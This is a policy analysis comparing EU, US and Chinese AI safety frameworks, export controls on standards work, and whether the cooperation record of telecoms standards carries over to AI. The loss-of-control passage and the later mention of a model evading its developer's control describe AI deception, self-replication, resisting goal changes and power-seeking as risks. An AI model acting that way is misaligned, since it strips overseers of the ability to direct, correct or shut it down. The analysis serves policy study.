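All three systems address the danger that a model could help someone build a weapon, but only the European and Chinese ones treat people losing control of a model as a separate risk. The European document is a code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act until a harmonised standard exists.

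| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Code of practice, July 2025 | NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, second draft, January 2025 | *AI Safety Governance Framework* 2.0, September 2025 |
| Weapons | Test the model, estimate the risk and compare it with limits set beforehand | Anticipate misuse, measure it and manage it before release | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training and limit access to dangerous knowledge |
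| Loss of control | The same steps as for weapons | Outside its scope | A named risk; people must keep final control |
| Who sets the limit | The developer, with EU officials able to object | The developer | Risk grades, without pass marks for a dangerous model |
| Force | Voluntary means of meeting legal duties | Voluntary | Guidance |

In an invented example, a developer asks two groups of beginners to plan the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. The group without the AI model completes 10% of the steps correctly, and the group with it completes 22%. The European code requires the developer to define risk levels in advance, with a margin for error. If the developer had set its limit at 25% and its margin at 5 percentage points, it would have to add safeguards once the result reached 20%, so the 22% result would require them. It would then report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

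NIST's draft recommends much the same sequence, including deciding beforehand what risk would be unacceptable, but nobody reviews the result and developers can ignore the advice. The Chinese framework starts earlier, telling developers to remove sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles before training. That is simple to require, but a model can still combine harmless facts into dangerous advice. A test like the one above would show whether it does.

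Loss of control is harder to test. The European code defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources. The first version of the Chinese framework described a similar danger, in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power over people. Neither document prescribes a particular test or score. Chinese and European officials appear to have the same risk in mind, while NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse by people.

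American companies do face rules on loss of control in California and Europe. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including weapons assistance and a model that evades its developer's control, and how they use national and international standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the European code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies, but the Act applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe whether or not they sign the code.

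A limit is of little use unless someone in the company has the authority to enforce it. The code requires a developer to assign four responsibilities to named people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and independently checking it. The developer must also give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies needed clarification, above all on how to divide the four responsibilities, so in October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis and checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires named people to be responsible but does not prescribe this division.

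### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at the same event a year later. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI, based in Shanghai, with a mission to promote open-source cooperation, reduce inequality in access and keep AI safe. Xi Jinping told the conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

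Zweifel-Keegan sees it as an apparent response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The two have different purposes, so countries could in principle join both, but governments now have a Chinese and an American group to choose between. Decoupling is a more direct cause here than in most of the committees. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues in a comparison of the US and Chinese AI plans of 2025 that Beijing developed its image as a champion of multilateral cooperation in direct opposition to American export controls.

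So far the new organisation is not a rival to ISO. With 29 signatories it is smaller than SC 42 alone, and its reported goals do not include writing technical standards. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance points to ISO, IEC and the ITU for that work. A group of friendly governments could still agree on a common position before an ISO ballot or an ITU conference, which was the idea behind the Belt and Road standards forum that Beijing left out of its 2021 strategy.

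Zweifel-Keegan argues that open models spread the use of Chinese standards. During the conference, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest model with public weights. Companies that adapt such a model and build tools around it may come to depend on its design. An American order that briefly made Anthropic cut off foreign users probably helped the Chinese case, since a government can't be cut off this way from a model it has downloaded. But a popular model is a product, not a standard, and customers can switch to another if their tools work with both.

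### Summits and surviving contacts

The United States and China disagreed publicly about global AI governance at the summits of 2026. In February Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that Washington rejected global governance of AI, though both countries endorsed the summit's general declaration. At a UN meeting in May, China's vice-minister of science backed frameworks led by the United Nations. Brookings, a Washington research institute, titled its August review of the meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

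The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* had described the underlying difference a year earlier. China treats AI as infrastructure that each state should control, while the United States treats it as a source of economic growth to develop with private companies and democratic allies. Just Security found that the two governments' plans were more alike than their speeches, and that they increasingly agreed on three central parts of policy. It also considered the American plan more binding, because the Chinese one came from a conference and not directly from the government.

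The American and Chinese governments still talk. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. Two weeks earlier, two Chinese AI experts had joined a panel on Capitol Hill by video at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. Wong and Fedasiuk urge the United States to take part in multilateral talks even if China's engagement has been partly for show.

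Contacts between Europe and China deal more directly with standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, spoke at a standards forum during the Shanghai conference in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), he and Chinese counterparts, including the institute that runs China's AI standards work and the national committee that mirrors SC 42, discussed testing methods, governance and where the two systems might complement each other. Hallensleben argued that the next standards should focus on measurable quality and on tests for particular uses. Measurement methods are a promising subject for such talks because two governments can use the same test and set different pass marks.

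## Whether the telecoms record applies to AI safety standards

The record of the telecoms standards bodies is a good guide to AI safety only where the reasons companies kept working together in those bodies also apply.

### Why companies stayed, and whether they would for AI

The most obvious reason for a single mobile standard was that phones have to work on foreign networks. AI safety procedures don't have to match across countries. If an American and a Chinese developer use different methods to check whether their models help with cyberattacks, a customer in Brazil can still use either model. The difference matters only to someone who wants to compare the results, such as a regulator or a large buyer.

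Patent royalties rewarded companies for taking part in 5G even when politics closed their markets. Hardly anyone owns a patent that every AI risk assessment must use, so AI developers earn no royalties from helping to write safety standards. Patents also made it risky to exclude a rival. One commenter on the 2020 rule warned BIS that a company excluded from a standards body had the opportunity and incentive to use its patents against that body's standards. An excluded AI developer has no such patents, so keeping Chinese developers out of a safety committee would harm American companies much less than keeping Huawei out of 5G.

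Exporters gain from a certificate that every country accepts. Suppose a safety assessment costs $500,000 and ten countries each require their own. A company that sells in all ten pays $5 million instead of $500,000 for one shared certificate. The extra $4.5 million is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion a year, but more than a fifth for a start-up that earns $20 million. Small exporters therefore have the most to gain relative to their revenue, but they are the least able to pay an engineer to sit on committees. The saving also depends on governments accepting the certificate, and the European Commission declined to accept ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act.

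Governments have a reason to cooperate on AI safety that they never had with 5G, because a model released in one country could help somebody make a pathogen that puts people everywhere at risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists risks that no country can manage alone among the reasons why rivals work together on strategic technology. It also points out that a leading country sometimes gives a safety technique away. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons.

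This reason matters more to governments than to companies. A phone maker has to follow the 5G standard or nobody can use its phones, but a developer that skips a safety test still has a working model and gets it to customers sooner. Any harm comes later and falls mostly on other people. Each government also benefits when the other country's developers are careful, whether or not its own are, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the other. Companies kept a single mobile standard out of self-interest, without a treaty, but most of the pressure to follow a safety standard would have to come from laws or large customers.

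### Six kinds of AI standard

| Kind of standard | What happens if countries differ | Closest earlier case | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | People have to translate terms | Routine work in ISO and IEC | Strong |
| Management systems | Exporters need several certificates | ISO/IEC 42001 in China and Europe | Strong |
| Test methods | Nobody can compare results | Measuring 6G error-correcting codes | Moderate |
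| Capability thresholds | A model too dangerous for one country goes on sale in another | None close | Weak |
| Incident reporting | Warnings arrive late or never | Security flaws and radio interference | Moderate |
| Protocols between AI agents | Agents can't work together | Wi-Fi and WAPI | Strong |

Committees can usually agree on vocabulary because their members are writing down what they already know. For the same reason, Bucknall and colleagues see little danger that shared protocols of this kind would help a rival or reveal secrets. Definitions matter more once a law depends on them, as the European definition of risk shows, but a table of equivalent terms can reconcile most differences.

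The evidence on management system standards is direct, because Americans and Chinese already write them together in SC 42. China and Europe have each adopted some of these standards and written their own versions of others, so a common core with regional additions looks likely. This split would be much milder than the one China's WAPI mandate threatened in 2004, because a company can hold two certificates at once.

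In 3GPP, rivals including Huawei, Apple and Samsung have been working out how to compare 6G codes before choosing one. AI developers could likewise agree how many questions to ask a model, how to score the answers and how to report uncertainty. Exporters also have an interest in shared tests. A commenter told BIS that if China moved to its own benchmark, Chinese manufacturers and officials would specify all the testing details, putting American manufacturers at a disadvantage in China.

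Unlike radio tests, AI safety tests may need to be partly secret. A phone maker can read the conformity test in advance and still has to build a phone that passes it. An AI developer that has read the test questions can train its model on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones. An AI test standard may therefore have to publish its method and keep its questions private, which is not how 3GPP works.

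Capability thresholds, the results at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, are closer to the bans on Huawei's base stations, which each government decided for itself, than to anything in mobile standards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that several countries could define thresholds together and agree on what should happen when a model crosses one.

American policy is moving the other way. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities, but the benchmark for deciding which models it covers is to be classified, so an international committee couldn't adopt it as a standard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the secrecy to a fear that published thresholds would reveal something about American cyber operations.

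Differences in thresholds could also do more damage than differences in any other kind of AI standard, because once a developer in the most permissive country publishes a model for download, other countries' limits do little to keep it out.

For incident reporting, Bucknall and colleagues propose starting with a common definition of an AI incident. If one country counts a leak of customer records and another counts only physical injuries, their totals can't be compared. A standard would also have to specify which incidents a company must report, in what detail and to whom. Existing databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private.

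Export controls have already hindered similar exchanges about computer security. One organisation told BIS that it had lost valuable and possibly urgent information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities because of the restrictions. Another commenter feared that listed companies, once excluded, would keep the flaws they found to themselves. Radio interference is an older parallel. A country that suffers it needs a foreign government to act, and states have long taken such disputes to the ITU. The parallel is limited because victims of interference can easily detect it, while a developer may be the only one to know that its model misbehaved in a laboratory.

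Among AI standards, protocols for communication between agents most closely resemble 5G. If a traveller's agent is to book a flight through an airline's agent, both must use the same message format, and each needs a way to check whom the other represents. A split might follow the pattern of WAPI, which used the same radio as Wi-Fi but a different security method. American and Chinese agents might share a message format but rely on different authorities to vouch for them. Translating between formats in software costs less than adding a second radio to a phone, so a split would be less disruptive than one in mobile standards. These protocols affect security but have little bearing on dangerous capabilities, so the mobile record is most useful for the AI standards least relevant to the gravest risks.

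### Listed developers in standards work

Several Chinese organisations that build or test advanced models are on the US Entity List. Besides Huawei, they include SenseTime and iFlytek, listed in October 2019, and Zhipu, listed in January 2025. In 2025 Washington also added 80 organisations at once, including foreign units of the server maker Inspur but not DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. That year it also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the few Chinese institutes developing expertise in evaluating models. Asia Society expects the listing to make it awkward for BAAI to take part in official talks.

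Alibaba, whose employee Qing An leads SC 42's project on generative AI, is a less clear case. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies. China responded two weeks later by restricting 56 American entities, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). In November the Commerce Department put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on the Entity List over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon's list does not itself require export licences, and the November listing names the subsidiary, not the parent. American delegates can therefore still discuss the draft with Qing An, though a cautious employer might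 want to consult its lawyers again.

The list is also unpredictable. BIS added to it every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that an interagency committee had meanwhile cleared at least 75 Chinese entities for listing, including some in AI modelling, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. An organisation's expert could therefore be unlisted at one meeting and listed by the next.

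The 2022 exemption, which BIS widened in 2024, lets Americans share low-level information with any listed organisation for a standard meant for publication. Two hypothetical exchanges illustrate which questions this settles and which remain open.

The exemption permits exchanges like the following. SC 42 is drafting a method for measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests. At a closed meeting, with a Huawei engineer present, an American engineer argues that 100 requests are too few. If a model complies with 5 requests out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If it complies with 50 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. She then sends the group a short program that does the calculation.

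Her explanation and her program are almost certainly in the low-level categories, and she is sharing them to write a standard that ISO will publish, so she needs no licence. But if the Huawei engineer asks her over lunch how her company trains its models to refuse requests, the exemption does not cover her answer, because it has nothing to do with the draft. She would need a licence unless the information is already public.

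The doubtful exchange concerns a test of whether a model gives a novice real help in making a toxin. The same engineer thinks the proposed test is too easy. To prove it, she shows the group, which now includes an expert from BAAI, ten unpublished questions and the answers her company's model gave. One answer lists steps for producing ricin, a plant poison.

She is still helping to write a standard for publication. But American rules also control proprietary information about producing ricin because of its use as a weapon, so that information falls outside the low-level categories. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the prompts and results of such tests can therefore need a licence even when colleagues share them inside the United States. Colleagues from the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperates against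 chemical and biological weapons, often need no licence. China is not a member, so taking BAAI off the Entity List would not remove the problem.

Lawyers could disagree about this exchange on at least four points:

- **The questions.** A question may contain nothing beyond what is in a textbook, or its wording may give away which step is hardest.
- **The answers.** A model may assemble its answer entirely from public sources, which the rules do not control. Bloomfield and colleagues think a new combination of public facts may still count as new controlled information.
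- **Publication.** If the committee publishes the method but keeps the questions in a confidential annex, one lawyer would say that the standard is published. Another would say that the questions are part of it.
- **What a standard is.** BIS defines it as a document or other writing that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. After the 2020 rule a commenter asked for standardised benchmarks to be named in the definition, and BIS has not done this.

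If the answer described an agent modified for military use, the State Department's arms-export rules could apply, and the BIS exemption does not affect those. The engineer could avoid most of the risk by explaining the test using a harmless organism, a substitute that developers already use in some of their own tests. Her colleagues would then have to trust that the test also works for dangerous ones.

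OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general permission to run tests of this kind without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exception for approved organisations, possibly limited to foreign specialists from low-risk countries. Neither change would likely help a Chinese expert in SC 42.

### Proposals for working with a rival

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society noted soon afterwards that Beijing had announced this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement.

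Asia Society expects expert bodies to exchange evaluation techniques under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. It bases this partly on the first official dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024. Generalists from the White House and the foreign ministries ran that meeting, and the talks did not continue after the change of American president. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy also proposes starting modestly, by exchanging information about risks and ways of assessing them, without expecting an agreement.

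The telecoms record is hard to apply to AI safety standards because technical expertise and the authority to act on it belong to different people. The American government's AI standards centre, CAISI, has arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't stop a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own, although some of its members do. By contrast, an engineer in 3GPP understands the design and can usually commit her employer to it.

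An expert body may also be less separate from politics than it appears. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Unofficial contacts between the two countries have been steadier. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the governments are not coordinating on standards, but joint research on governance has grown. For example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for the most advanced models.

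Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is the most developed case for sharing test methods without sharing models. Each country would act on safety for its own reasons, and the two would warn each other of new threats and share ways to test for dangerous capabilities. The US would not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the proposal does not depend on them.

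Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about testing. They think rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on written protocols and research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about a model. Sheehan accepts that learning how to test for a capability can come close to learning how to build it. If technical exchanges prove too risky, he would limit the two sides to discussing testing in general terms.

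Some Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system itself, according to Asia Society, and Washington tends to interpret this as a request for American technology.

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread. These are also the subjects on which export rules most restrict what an engineer can say in a committee. Unlike an engineer in SC 42, a government can authorise its officials to disclose something. It would therefore make sense for governments to discuss sensitive test content with each other, if it is discussed at all, and for the standards bodies to handle sampling, scoring and reporting.

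Government safety institutes could also supply drafts to standards bodies. Singapore has come closest to this. Its AI Verify Foundation built Project Moonshot, a testing platform that an international network of safety institutes used alongside a British one in a trial exercise, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. Singapore later proposed the ISO method for testing generative AI. A Chinese-American effort is harder to imagine while CAISI has orders to secure American dominance of AI standards, because other members of the standards bodies would read its drafts with that in mind. Teng, an adviser to an American foundation for US-China relations, wants both governments to align their safety standards for advanced models, according to China Daily, a Chinese state outlet with reason to feature such calls.

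### The case against common standards

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a prevailing assumption in the United States that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of advanced AI is impossible, and notes that many see China itself as the threat.

One worry is that sharing safety work improves a rival's models. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, has made them more useful as well as safer. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even if an adversary used it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages reliably, especially before sharing the technique. The worry applies much less to rules for keeping records or reporting results, because a developer learns almost nothing from them about building a better model.

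Others fear that a common standard would be a bad one. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies both use standards bodies to advance their own interests, and that political pressure could weaken the science in a safety protocol. They regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception. American critics such as Wong and Fedasiuk, who see Chinese AI safety policy as largely a matter of regime security, would presumably expect worse. An international standard that avoided political content, as SC 42's mostly have, would meet part of this concern but leave out the subject that Beijing's own tests stress most.

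A stronger objection is that nobody could enforce a common standard. Networks reject a phone that breaks the rules, but nothing comparable happens to a developer that breaks a safety rule. Customers in each country would have to rely on auditors from the other. Sheehan thinks binding agreements probably aren't possible for now. He argues that talks are still worthwhile because officials can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't tell whether it will act.

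Better verification might narrow the gap. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or whether the developer used a particular dataset. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that inspectors saw only what the treaty allowed. A rival that helped build the checking tools might hide a weakness in them, so the researchers favour developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Most of these methods are still at an early stage.

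Enforcement matters most for thresholds, where a false statement could hide a dangerous model. It matters less for test methods, because anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for download, so American testers can check results for those models. The leading American models are mostly available only as online services, so Chinese testers, if they can get access at all, see answers given with the company's safeguards in place and can't examine the underlying model.
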